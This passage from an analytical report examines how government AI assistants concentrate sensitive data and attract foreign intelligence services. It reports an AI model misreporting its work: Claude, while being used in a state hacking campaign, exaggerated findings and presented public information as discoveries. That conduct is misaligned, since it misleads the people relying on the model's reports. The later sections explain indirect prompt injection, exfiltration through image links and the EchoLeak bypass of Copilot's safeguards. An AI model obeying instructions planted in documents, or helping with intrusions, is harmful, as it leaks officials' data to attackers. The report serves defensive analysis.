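Officials may classify combined data only if the combination reveals something new and they can explain the damage to national security. Having a lot of data in one place is not enough. The manual also allows an unclassified guide to be protected as CUI, because its entries together may identify critical information.

Some classification specialists doubt that the rule should often be needed. FAS's *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a handbook chapter based on a 1992 article, starts from the intuition that unclassified items should not add up to a secret, and stresses that classification always has drawbacks. Another text on the FAS website argues that if a compilation is sensitive, officials should have classified some of its individual items. In the ministry's case, that might mean classifying the catering contract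 and the leave calendar. The caterer's staff would then need clearances, and the classified calendar would make it harder for 180 families to plan their summer holidays.

### Why the rule is hard to apply to an assistant

The rule works best for a finished document, which somebody can compare with the guide before sending it out. An assistant's index contains the parts of many compilations that nobody has put together yet. A collection of two million chunks has about two trillion pairs, since n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A reviewer checking one pair a second would need more than 60,000 years. Even then, the reviewer would not see the full picture of the deployment, which takes four records.

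Access filters do not solve this, because they check one chunk at a time. If an officer may read each of the four records, the filter passes all four to the model. Even though each record is labeled correctly, the model's answer may combine them to reveal a secret that the officer has no need to know.

The procedures are also slow compared with an assistant, which answers in seconds. Officials must review a guide at least every five years, and they have up to a year to add an urgent decision to it. Staff who are unsure about a document refer it to a classification office, but nobody could refer every answer an assistant gives.

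Software could do some of the checking, because the manual already requires officials to supply a machine-readable copy of each guide. A program could compare the assistant's answers with the guide's entries before the officer sees them, though it would catch only the compilations that somebody had anticipated. It would also need to check earlier answers, because an officer might ask about the canteen on Monday and the squadron's leave on Thursday, and the two answers would then appear together only in the prompt log.

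It is also unclear what counts as a compilation. NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), defines one as an aggregate of "pre-existing unclassified items". An answer that lists the four records fits that definition, but if the model writes "4 Squadron will deploy on 1 June", the sentence is arguably new information that needs its own classification. The index is also a difficult case, because its size alone doesn't justify classifying it, yet anyone who can search it can combine the records. The safer policy is to treat an index as classified if it holds all the parts of a known classified compilation, though this doesn't cover compilations that haven't been identified.

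### What auditors found in public data

*Information Environment* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how outsiders could combine the digital traces that military personnel, their families and their equipment leave in public. GAO reviewed 228 relevant documents from the 353 its literature search found, and interviewed defence officials. Its investigators also searched the ordinary web, sites behind logins, and the dark web, sometimes covertly.

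GAO used the results to write four realistic fictional scenarios. In one, an adversary tracks an aircraft carrier. A news article announces the deployment and the number of people aboard, Navy press releases confirm port visits, and ship-tracking websites give coordinates. Relatives post photographs from the dock, and the ship's public affairs team lists promotions and squadrons in a private social media group. The adversary could predict the ship's route, or identify sailors' families and put pressure on them.

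Another scenario combines photographs of training with equipment manuals for sale on the dark web to expose military capabilities. The third shows how a senior officer could be tracked to a conference using a press release, a spouse's photograph from the hotel lobby and a child's game with access to the officer's phone. The last starts with a press release about a service member who had completed sniper training. GAO's investigators used an identifier in that release to find the person's date of birth and photographs of family members. GAO also cites Duke University research in which data brokers sold details of service members for as little as 12.5 cents each.

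The sniper case is the best evidence of the four, because the investigators made the connections themselves. For the carrier, they found many of the pieces but did not measure how accurately an adversary could predict its route. Officials in the Pentagon's intelligence and security office called the scenarios realistic and plausible. Their expert opinion is useful, but it doesn't establish how often such an attempt would succeed.

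GAO also found that the department was poorly organised to deal with the problem. Three of the five offices it examined in the Office of the Secretary of Defense had issued relevant policies, but all were narrow. Officials tended to pass responsibility to each other. One official who worked on keeping essential missions running did not understand how digital footprints could cause a mission to fail.

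Of ten military services and agencies, only the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had completed all four required kinds of security assessment. The Army, the Air Force and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had assessed only operations security, which means hiding signs of what a force is about to do. The Navy and the Space Force had completed none, and three others could not show that they had done any. In its summary, GAO says that most components assessed only operations security, but its own count is worse, since half of them had no assessment to show.

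The department agreed with 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations and partly agreed with the other, noting that it has limited authority over what people do online in their own time. That limit would not apply to an internal assistant, whose records the department controls. GAO excluded cybersecurity and information security from its study, so it did not examine systems such as GenAI.mil. Records in such systems may be easier to combine than public ones, because staff numbers and unit names make them simple to match.

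### How well models identify people from scattered text

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could work out who had written pseudonymous posts. So that they could check the answers, they mostly used people who had publicly linked their accounts, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. They also split some users' posts into two profiles and tried to match the halves.

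In the first experiment, an AI agent received a summary of a person's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and searched the web for the author. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Other experiments used a fixed sequence of steps. A model extracted personal details from the posts, an embedding search found similar profiles, and stronger models chose the best match and estimated how likely it was to be correct.

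In the table, recall is the share of people the system correctly identified, and precision is the share of its guesses that were right.

| Test | People to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifies Hacker News users | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Agent identifies scientists from interviews | 33 | 27% | 82% |
| Fixed steps match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45.1% | 99% |
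| Fixed steps match two halves of Reddit users' film posts | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

The LinkedIn test had about 89,000 candidate accounts. An older matching method that compares lists of attributes reached 0.1% recall at the same precision. Embedding search alone reached 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from a model reasoning about the candidates.

The film test comes closest to measuring compilation, because it shows how the identification rate rose with the number of films a user had mentioned. At 90% precision, the system identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves of their posts, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

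The interviews are more like a government prompt log. An AI interviewer asked scientists how they used AI in their work, and Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts. The agent identified nine of 33 scientists and got two wrong, although Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches by hand. A prompt log usually includes the official's name already, but the same method might identify an unnamed source or contractor whom officials discuss.

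Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. Another difficulty for a real attacker is that many searches have no right answer. If π is the share of searches that have a true match, then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F),

where T is the rate of correct matches and M the rate of wrong ones when a match exists, and F is the rate of false matches when none exists. Suppose T is 50%, M is 5% and F is 1%. If every search has a match, precision is 91%. If only one in a hundred does, it falls to about 32%, because most of the system's guesses now come from searches with nothing to find.

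When true matches are rare, an attacker can limit false ones by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, their system could still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision. An intelligence service searching thousands of ordinary leave calendars for one deployment would face the same problem and might well accept a low success rate.

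### Inference and lucky guessing

Finding a hidden fact is harder to score than identifying a person. For *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) wrote 128 questions that a competitor might ask about a company, such as whether it was preparing to raise money, and created sixteen fictional firms with private facts and public records. This gave 1,842 answers to score. Four language models each received a firm's whole public record. Al Ameen's own software, which uses no language model, provided two more sets of answers.

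For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six language models gave a correct answer for any firm. A program that read no documents and always gave the most common answer got 479 of 1,842 answers right, while the language models got between 55 and 212. The models scored lower partly because they could decline to answer, but the comparison shows that an answer can be correct without drawing on the documents. Most firms are not about to be taken over, for example, so "no" is usually right even when the documents don't mention a takeover.

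Al Ameen separates the two effects with the formula

score = L × R + G,

where L is the share of answers that the record supports, R is the share of those that the reader gets right, and G is the share of all answers that the reader gets right by luck. If a record supports 20% of the answers, a reader finds 80% of those, and lucky guesses add 25 points, the score is 41%. Anyone who took that as the amount of leakage would overestimate it by a factor of two.

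To check that the six models could read, Al Ameen took 235 facts that none of them had found and stated them in plain news articles. The models then recovered between 51% and 73% of these facts, which suggests that many of the earlier failures came from missing evidence. But each added fact was stated in one place, so the test measured reading rather than the ability to combine clues. It provides little evidence about whether a model would have found the helicopter deployment.

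Public logs list the web addresses for which companies obtain security certificates. In these logs, Al Ameen counted a numbered series of addresses belonging to the software company Palantir. The series grew from 38 addresses in October 2023 to 483 in August 2026. One address reveals little, but the series seems to show how fast the company was adding deployments. Al Ameen had no private Palantir figures to check this against.

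Cost is unlikely to prevent such analysis, since running a language model once over the records of all sixteen fictional firms cost between $0.03 and $2.73. The main uncertainty is how often scattered government records contain enough evidence to support a correct inference.

### The mosaic theory and its critics

Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, records can become more sensitive when combined. US agencies have used this theory to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people ask for federal records. An agency might withhold a catering contract because an adversary could combine it with other information. If a judge asks what that other information is, the agency may reply that it doesn't know what the adversary has, or that the answer is secret.

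*The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) accepts that the theory is "essentially valid" but argues that agencies applied it in "unfalsifiable" ways that invited abuse. Agencies relied on it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Pozen wanted judges to examine their claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly writes that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that governments usually offer it as an argument. Davis, a scholar of government secrecy, told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding material even when the danger is doubtful.

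The criticism is persuasive because almost any record could belong to some damaging combination. If that possibility were enough to justify secrecy, an agency could withhold almost any record it holds. The same reasoning could lead a security office to block every useful search in an assistant. The Defense Department's manual guards against this by requiring officials to explain the damage and what the combination reveals that the separate records do not, but it does not require them to test whether a reader could actually infer it.

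Senior Circuit Judge Williams recalls in a court opinion that in 1982 William Webster, then director of the FBI, described a test called Operation Mosaic. It examined what seemingly innocuous records released under FOIA could reveal.

In 1966, during the Vietnam War, the US military investigated the poor results of American bombing in a study called Purple Dragon. It found that weak operational security was giving the enemy advance warning, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Purple Dragon Study*. Al Ameen, citing earlier work, reports that the enemy had used routine flight filings to anticipate a third of bombing missions, and that changes in procedure cut this to one in twenty.

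That is good evidence that ordinary paperwork can reveal an operation, but weaker evidence for the mosaic theory. The U.S. Air Force's *AF adopts new dragon* describes existing procedures that let Hanoi receive flight plans directly, and anyone who has a flight plan has little need to combine it with other records.

### How to test for a real risk

A claim that combined records reveal a secret can be tested once somebody names the secret, the records and the person who could obtain them. The ministry could then give analysts or language models the unclassified records that existed a month before each of fifty past deployments. It should mix the revealing records with ordinary ones from the same time, because four clues look much more obvious to somebody who already knows the answer. The analysts or models would have to name the unit, place and date. The ministry should also include fifty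 periods without a deployment, to count false alarms.

It would then compare the scores from guessing without the records, using only the most revealing record, and using all the records together. These invented results show how to interpret the scores.

| Guessing | Best single record | All records | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 60% | Combining the records reveals the deployment |
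| 5% | 55% | 60% | One record reveals most of it and needs protection itself |
| 5% | 6% | 7% | These readers found almost nothing, so the risk remains speculative |

Low scores would not settle the matter permanently, because a better reader might succeed. When Al Ameen added one more reader to the company experiment, the number of questions that no reader could answer fell from 61 to 56. The ministry would therefore have to repeat the test with newer models.

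It should also repeat the test with one record missing each time. If the score falls sharply without the catering contract, the ministry could restrict access to the contract or make it less precise, perhaps by replacing "180 places" with "up to 400". In Al Ameen's experiment, replacing details with vaguer but true statements hid every targeted fact from the four language models. But each fact appeared in only one place, so a deployment that leaves traces in four offices would be harder to hide.

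Finally, the ministry should ask whether the adversary has an easier way to learn the same thing. If a satellite will photograph twelve helicopters at the port on 2 June, protecting the records only delays the discovery until then. In a crisis, though, a month's warning could matter a great deal.

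## Why a foreign intelligence service would choose this target

An intelligence service doesn't have enough people to attack every possible target, so it has to choose. To learn a ministry's secrets, it could break into twenty offices one by one or break into the AI assistant that has copied their files. A small model with invented numbers shows how much these options can differ.

### A model with twenty stores

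Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds, V the value to the service of what it would get, and C the cost of the attack. The service can then rank its targets by

pV / C,

the expected value per unit of cost. The cost includes staff time, software flaws that become useless once a defender spots them, and the diplomatic trouble of getting caught.

Suppose the ministry keeps its records in 20 separate stores. Each store is worth 1 to the service, and every pair that the service holds together is worth another 0.1, because combined records can reveal things that single records don't. A haul of k stores is therefore worth

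V(k) = k + 0.1 × k(k − 1)/2.

The service has a 20% chance of breaching each store, independently of the others, and each attack costs c. If it attacks all 20, it can expect to breach four, which are worth 4. The chance of getting both halves of any one of the 190 pairs is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the pairs add 190 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.76. In total, the service expects to get 4.76 for 20c, or about 0.24 per c.

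If the ministry merges everything into one store, the contents are worth 20 + 19 = 39. A single attack at cost c, with the same 20% chance of success, then has an expected yield of 0.2 × 39 = 7.8, about 33 times more per unit of cost.

Most of this advantage comes from having to break in only once, which would make the merged store 20 times better value for the service even if combining records revealed nothing new. Combining pairs of records multiplies that advantage by about 1.6.

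If the ministry loses as much as the service gains, its expected loss from the merged store is 39p, where p is the chance of a breach. To keep that loss at 4.76, the ministry has to cut p from 20% to about 12%.

A compromise would be to keep four stores, each combining the records of five offices.

| Arrangement | Expected haul at a 20% breach chance | Cost | Haul per c | Breach chance that keeps the expected loss at 4.76 |
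|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate stores | 4.76 | 20c | 0.24 | 20% |
| Four stores of five offices | 5.40 | 4c | 1.35 | 18% |
| One merged store | 7.80 | c | 7.80 | 12% |

An attacker still gets nearly six times better value from four stores than from twenty, but the ministry needs only a small improvement in security to make up for the merger. This supports giving different groups of analysts separate libraries, as some agencies do, as long as an intruder in one library can't easily get into the next.

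### Where the model could mislead

In the model, attacking the merged store costs the same as attacking a small one, which favors the attacker. An assistant on an accredited government cloud is probably harder to enter than a branch office's file server. But to make the merged store no more attractive than the scattered ones, the ministry would have to both cut the chance of a breach to 12% and raise the cost of an attack to 20c.

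The service in this example also makes only one attempt on each store, whereas a real service could try again. If it spent its 20c on 20 independent attempts against the merged store, it would have a 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, chance of getting in at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a defence that stops one attack will often stop a similar one later. Still, the 12% has to cover every attempt over the period that matters, and 20 independent attempts would reach it with a success rate of only about 0.65% each.

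A more serious problem is that an assistant usually doesn't replace the original stores. The index is a copy, and the offices keep their files. The service can then attack both, and the expected loss is

39q + 4.76(1 − q),

where q is the chance of a breach at the assistant. With q at 12%, this comes to about 8.9, nearly double the loss before the ministry had an assistant. No value of q above zero brings it back to 4.76. The ministry would also have to close some of the old stores or protect them better.

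Two storage arrangements with equal expected losses can also carry very different risks. A ministry with 20 separate stores will almost certainly lose something, but the chance that it loses everything is negligible. If it keeps everything in one store, it will probably lose nothing, but it has a 12% chance of losing everything. A ministry that could survive four leaks but not the exposure of all its sources should want the single store's breach chance to be well below 12%.

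The usual reply, and a good one, is that one store can be defended better than twenty. Twenty offices may each have an ageing server that no one monitors at night, while a central team can afford constant monitoring and can fix a known flaw everywhere at once. Going from 20% to 12% seems achievable for such a team. Whether governments and their suppliers actually achieve it has to be judged from the historical record, which includes several large stores that a central owner failed to protect.

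### The US personnel office, 2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on the US civil service, and at the time it also handled most of the government's background checks for security clearances. In June 2015 it announced that hackers had copied the personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former employees. In July it said they had also copied the background-check records of 21.5 million people. Of these, 1.8 million had never applied for a clearance and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. OPM later put the number of stolen fingerprint records at 5.6 million. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. The Chinese government denied responsibility.

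The clearance form is more than a hundred pages long and covers relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some mental health treatment. A foreign service could use the answers to find officials it might recruit or blackmail. It could also use the fingerprints to check whether a visitor travelling under a false name had once applied for a clearance.

Some of the value of the stolen OPM files came from combining them with other records. The CIA ran its own background checks, so many of its officers were not in OPM's files. Someone with a list of embassy staff could therefore look for supposed diplomats missing from the files. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the Beijing embassy as a precaution.

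Michael Hayden, who had led both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), said at the time that he would have taken the equivalent Chinese records without hesitation.

Merging records makes a strong defence affordable, but it doesn't ensure that anyone pays for one. OPM alone controlled its records and still defended them badly, though its inspector general had been warning about its security for years. According to a 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee, OPM learned in March 2014 that hackers were in its network, watched them for two months and then expelled them. It missed another intruder, who had entered that May with a contractor's login and who copied the background-check files over the summer.

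### US officials' email, 2023

Microsoft has far more security staff than most ministries, but in May and June 2023 hackers whom it linked to China read email in its cloud from 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US federal panel that investigated the intrusion. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. They also got into the accounts of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department restricts the export of advanced chips to China, and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing.

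The emails were useful because they were current. Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing that June, and emails from the weeks before such a visit can show what a government plans to ask for and what it expects the other side to refuse. A negotiating position may be worthless a month later, whereas OPM's files stay useful for decades because people can't change their relatives or fingerprints.

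The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A software flaw led the business email service to accept tokens signed with that key too. The board found that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised the company's security culture.

The model's assumption of independence does not hold here, because one key opened mailboxes at all of the organisations, even though each had its own administrators and passwords. If one key opens all 20 of the ministry's stores and has a 20% chance of being stolen, the expected haul from a single attack is again 0.2 × 39 = 7.8. So the table's second row holds only if the four stores have separate keys and administrator accounts.

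However, the hackers chose only about 500 people, though they could apparently have opened many more mailboxes. Each extra mailbox adds to the chance of discovery. The State Department discovered the hackers because it had paid for a more detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alert. A service may therefore take much less than the full 39 from a monitored store.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

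US law requires telephone companies to build their networks so they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, had reached the systems some companies use for this. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed much of the story in November. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information about court-ordered requests. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine affected US companies.

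Senior politicians' phone calls are obviously valuable to a foreign intelligence service, but so is information about wiretaps. If the service learns which phone numbers the FBI is monitoring, it can work out which of its agents the FBI has found, and warn them or feed them false information. It can also guess which agents are still safe. The agencies did not say publicly whose numbers were in the stolen material, so outsiders cannot tell whether China learned this much.

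Wiretap requests are the closest historical parallel to an assistant's prompt log, because both record what officials want to know. They seem to have attracted Chinese hackers before. In 2013 the Washington Post reported that the hackers who broke into Google a few years earlier had gained access to a database of US surveillance orders.

All three stores gave the intruders information that would have been very hard to collect piece by piece. But these cases are famous because the attacks succeeded and the intruders took a lot, so we can infer little from them about how often services attack small stores or fail against large ones. The wiretap information may also not have been the main aim of Salt Typhoon's hackers, who took a great deal besides. Estimating p would also require data on failed attempts, most of which stay secret.

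### How AI lowers the cost of breaking in

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it attributes to the Chinese state was using its Claude model to hack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

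Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

If labour is the main cost and people now do only 10–20% of the work, an attack costs between a tenth and a fifth of what it used to. The real saving is probably smaller, because the attackers had to build the software that directed Claude and check its results. Claude often exaggerated its findings, reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery.

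Lower attack costs don't change the model's factor of 33, because they apply to small stores as well as the merged one. But attacking all 20 separate stores would cost between 2c and 4c instead of 20c. Scattering records protected them partly because nobody had time to attack every office, and that protection weakens when software can attack 30 organisations in parallel. AI therefore also weakens the case for keeping records apart, though the chance of losing everything at once is still much lower when they are separate.

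Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four to six, 13% to 20% of the attacks worked, which is close to the model's 20%. The comparison is rough because the targets differed widely and Anthropic did not name them. The company published no technical evidence for outsiders to check its account against, and it could see only what the group did with Claude.

In March 2026 Microsoft was more cautious. It had seen hackers experiment with AI agents, but not on a large scale, and it thought the agents' unreliability was limiting their use. Most hackers used language models to write text and code while people stayed in control. The Chinese campaign was therefore probably unusual for its time.

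By the autumn Google was describing more advanced attacks. In one, reported in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used AI agents to take over a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work on their own, which its subtitle called "a significant threshold". According to DiMolfetta's *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026), one of the cases was an intrusion in the US aerospace sector that involved an AI hacking tool.

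AI may also help attackers find new flaws. Earlier in 2026, Google identified a criminal group with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believed the group had developed the exploit with AI. The group planned to use it against many victims at once, though Google's discovery may have prevented this. A service that can produce such exploits easily loses less when a defender discovers one, which lowers C, especially for well-guarded targets.

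The implications for classified systems are harder to judge. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the danger that Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, posed to them, but experts doubted his account. Classified networks are also separated from the internet, so a foreign service would need a way to reach one before an AI's hacking skill could help. GenAI.mil is on an unclassified network.

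### How AI helps sort what was stolen

A large collection of stolen files has little value if nobody can read it. Spending ten minutes on each of OPM's 21.5 million background files would have taken one analyst about 2,000 years of full-time work. Ordinary database searches could pick out people with large debts or relatives in a particular country, but someone had to read the interview notes.

Suppose a service in the model has stolen the merged store but has time to read the records of only four of the 20 offices. The theft is then worth 4.6 (4 for the offices and 0.6 for the six pairs among them) instead of 39. Software that could read the rest would increase the value of the theft more than eightfold, while halving the cost of the break-in would only double the value per unit of cost. For very large stores, better software for sorting through the records may matter more than a less costly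 break-in.

Anthropic reports that the Chinese group had Claude query databases at one technology company, pick out proprietary information and categorize its findings by intelligence value. In another example, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing its summary and approving what to take. The group seems to have passed its access to other teams afterwards, which suggests that the sorted results went to people who planned to use them.

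Microsoft has seen hackers use AI to turn a general aim into specific database searches, summarise files and emails, and choose the most valuable material to copy. Copying less data makes the theft harder to notice. Google's November findings also included Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI platforms to analyse stolen information, DiMolfetta reports.

Hackers who use a commercial model risk discovery by the company that runs it, which is how Anthropic caught the Chinese group. They can avoid this by running a model themselves. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) describes China-linked hackers who ran models inside their victims' cloud systems, which used the victims' computing power and left outsiders less to monitor. An intruder in the environment that hosts a government assistant might be able to run a model there in the same way, using it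 to sort the documents and sending out only a short summary.

An assistant's index and its users' projects already organise some of the files that a foreign intelligence service would otherwise have to sort. This makes the assistant a more attractive target than an ordinary file server, but the advantage will probably shrink as intelligence services get better at organising raw files. The prompt log will keep its value because it records what officials asked about the files, which a service can't learn by sorting them.

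False findings in espionage can do worse than waste time. An analyst who reads in a summary that an official is a secret informant needs to check the source document, because an invented claim could lead to an innocent person's arrest. But checking ten promising claims against the originals is still much less work than reading a million pages to find them.

### Has a state stolen data from a government assistant?

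As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing data from a government AI assistant. The break-in at McKinsey's Lilli was a security test of a company's assistant. Government agencies were among the targets of the campaign Anthropic discovered, but the attackers used Claude as a tool, and Anthropic did not report that they had stolen anything from an assistant.

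The closest public case is a breach of a system that US spy agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence (public and commercially available material). The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times story from 24 November, reports that the breach affected the CIA, the office of the director of national intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. Officials said it exposed unclassified information but no classified material. None of the reports describes the system as an AI assistant.

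Analysts search the hacked system, much as they would query an AI assistant. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quotes Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, who argues that the material itself is not secret and that the value lies in seeing what the agencies do with it. Someone who could see the analysts' searches would learn "U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". People make the same argument about prompt logs. However, Bernstein was explaining what an adversary could gain, and nobody has said publicly that the hackers saw any searches. Starks's own source called the exposure limited.

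It was also unclear who was responsible for the breach or what information it had compromised, according to the Associated Press' *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026). Some people familiar with the breach believe the hackers used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in 2026, and two of them told the New York Times that this and other early signs suggested China. Investigators had not confirmed it. The use of Artex is weak evidence by itself, since anyone has been able to get the tool since July and researchers have connected it with scores of attacks on businesses.

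The NSA said on 8 December that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It was responding to reports that it was slowing technological progress. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. The statement is good evidence that the NSA thinks foreign services want American AI technology, but it doesn't mention the documents and conversations that officials put into assistants. A service could want a company's research without planning to attack GenAI.mil.

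The lack of a confirmed theft is only slightly reassuring, because GenAI.mil has been open for just a year and a breach can take that long to become public. Hackers copied OPM's background-check files in the summer of 2014, and the public learned of it in July 2015. Governments may also keep a breach secret, especially if they are still watching the intruder.

Suppose that, before looking at the news, an analyst put the chance of a successful theft in the past year at 20%, and thought that such a theft would have become public by now with a probability of 30%. After finding no report, the analyst should lower the estimate to

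(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15.

Both starting numbers are guesses, but the small drop from 20% to 15% depends mainly on how quickly such thefts become public. If the analyst expected 90% of them to become public within a year, the same lack of public reports would lower the estimate from 20% to about 2%.

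## Attacks through the documents the assistant reads

A foreign intelligence service can attack an assistant by sending a document that the assistant will read, without breaking into the assistant itself. If the assistant follows instructions in an email, the sender gains some of the access of the official using the assistant. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In a related attack, called poisoning, the service plants false passages in the assistant's document collection to mislead officials.

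### Why a model follows instructions in a document

The model receives its standing instructions, the official's question and the retrieved chunks as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains that nothing inside the model separates tokens that are instructions from tokens that are only material to work on. In the article's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey as if the recruiter had written the line.

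Programmers can prevent SQL injection, the flaw that CodeWall found in McKinsey's Lilli, by sending the database a fixed command and passing any outside text separately, so the database never runs that text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for outside text. An operator can label an email as untrusted, but the label is just more text, and the model may ignore it.

Suppose the embassy of the country with the port sends the ministry's desk officer an email containing instructions for the assistant. A week later, the officer asks for a summary of the port talks. The search returns the embassy's email along with the ministry's notes on its fallback offer. The access filter has worked correctly, since the officer is allowed to read both. But the model now has the embassy's instructions and the ministry's fallback offer in the same input. Security specialists call a program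 in this position a "confused deputy", because an outsider can trick it into using authority that the outsider lacks.

### Three conditions for theft

The software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) that an attacker can steal data through the documents an assistant reads if the assistant can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, but the model might still follow the attacker's instructions and give the official a false answer.

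The least obvious condition is a way to get data out, because the assistant doesn't have to be able to send email. If the chat window displays images from the web, the user's browser requests each one from a web address. That address can include stolen text, which whoever runs the server can then read. A web address usually has room for a paragraph or two, which is enough for a fallback offer, though copying two million chunks this way would be slow.

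Any useful government assistant meets the first condition, and most meet the second. Even without access to inboxes, GenAI.mil reads web search results and any files from outsiders that its users upload. Its search queries are a poor way for an attacker to get data out, because they go to Google.

By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 cases in which researchers demonstrated such attacks on AI products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which the data left. This stops the theft, but the model remains just as easy to mislead.

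### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could steal data from a user's emails and files by sending that user one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past a series of safeguards. Most of these were at a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees.

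| Trust boundary | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email enters the mailbox | Spam and malware filters | The email was plain text with no malware |
| The email reaches the model | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The instructions seemed to be meant for the human recipient |
| The email joins internal documents | None that kept them apart | Copilot gave the model both in one text |
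| The answer reaches the chat window | A filter that removes links to outside websites | The filter missed a less common way of writing links and images |
| The browser contacts another server | A list of approved sites | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it |

Aim Security called this a "zero-click" attack because the user didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that made the search return the email. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), the email covered several common office topics, so that many ordinary questions would retrieve it. It also had Copilot leave the email out of its answer, so the user had little chance of noticing that the email was the source of the attack.

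The failure at the third boundary made the rest of the attack possible. A better link filter would have stopped this version, but the model would still have received outside instructions along with internal files.

EchoLeak's severity score depends on who assessed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, rates it 9.3 out of 10, or critical. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the US government's database, shows 7.5 after a change in February 2026. The lower score is based on the assumption that the flaw affects only the system that contains it. Neither score reflects how sensitive a particular organisation's documents are.

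Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found further problems in May and then finished the repair on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Microsoft as saying that Aim's report let it fix the issue "before our customers were impacted". Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that five months was very slow for such a repair.

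Reddy and Gujral also report no evidence that real attackers used the flaw. Microsoft's statement is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it, because Microsoft holds most of the relevant records and the attack gave users almost nothing to report. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such a theft was possible, but not that one took place. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot before they reported the flaw, so the civil servants in Britain's trial of late 2024 may well have used a vulnerable version.

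### SearchLeak

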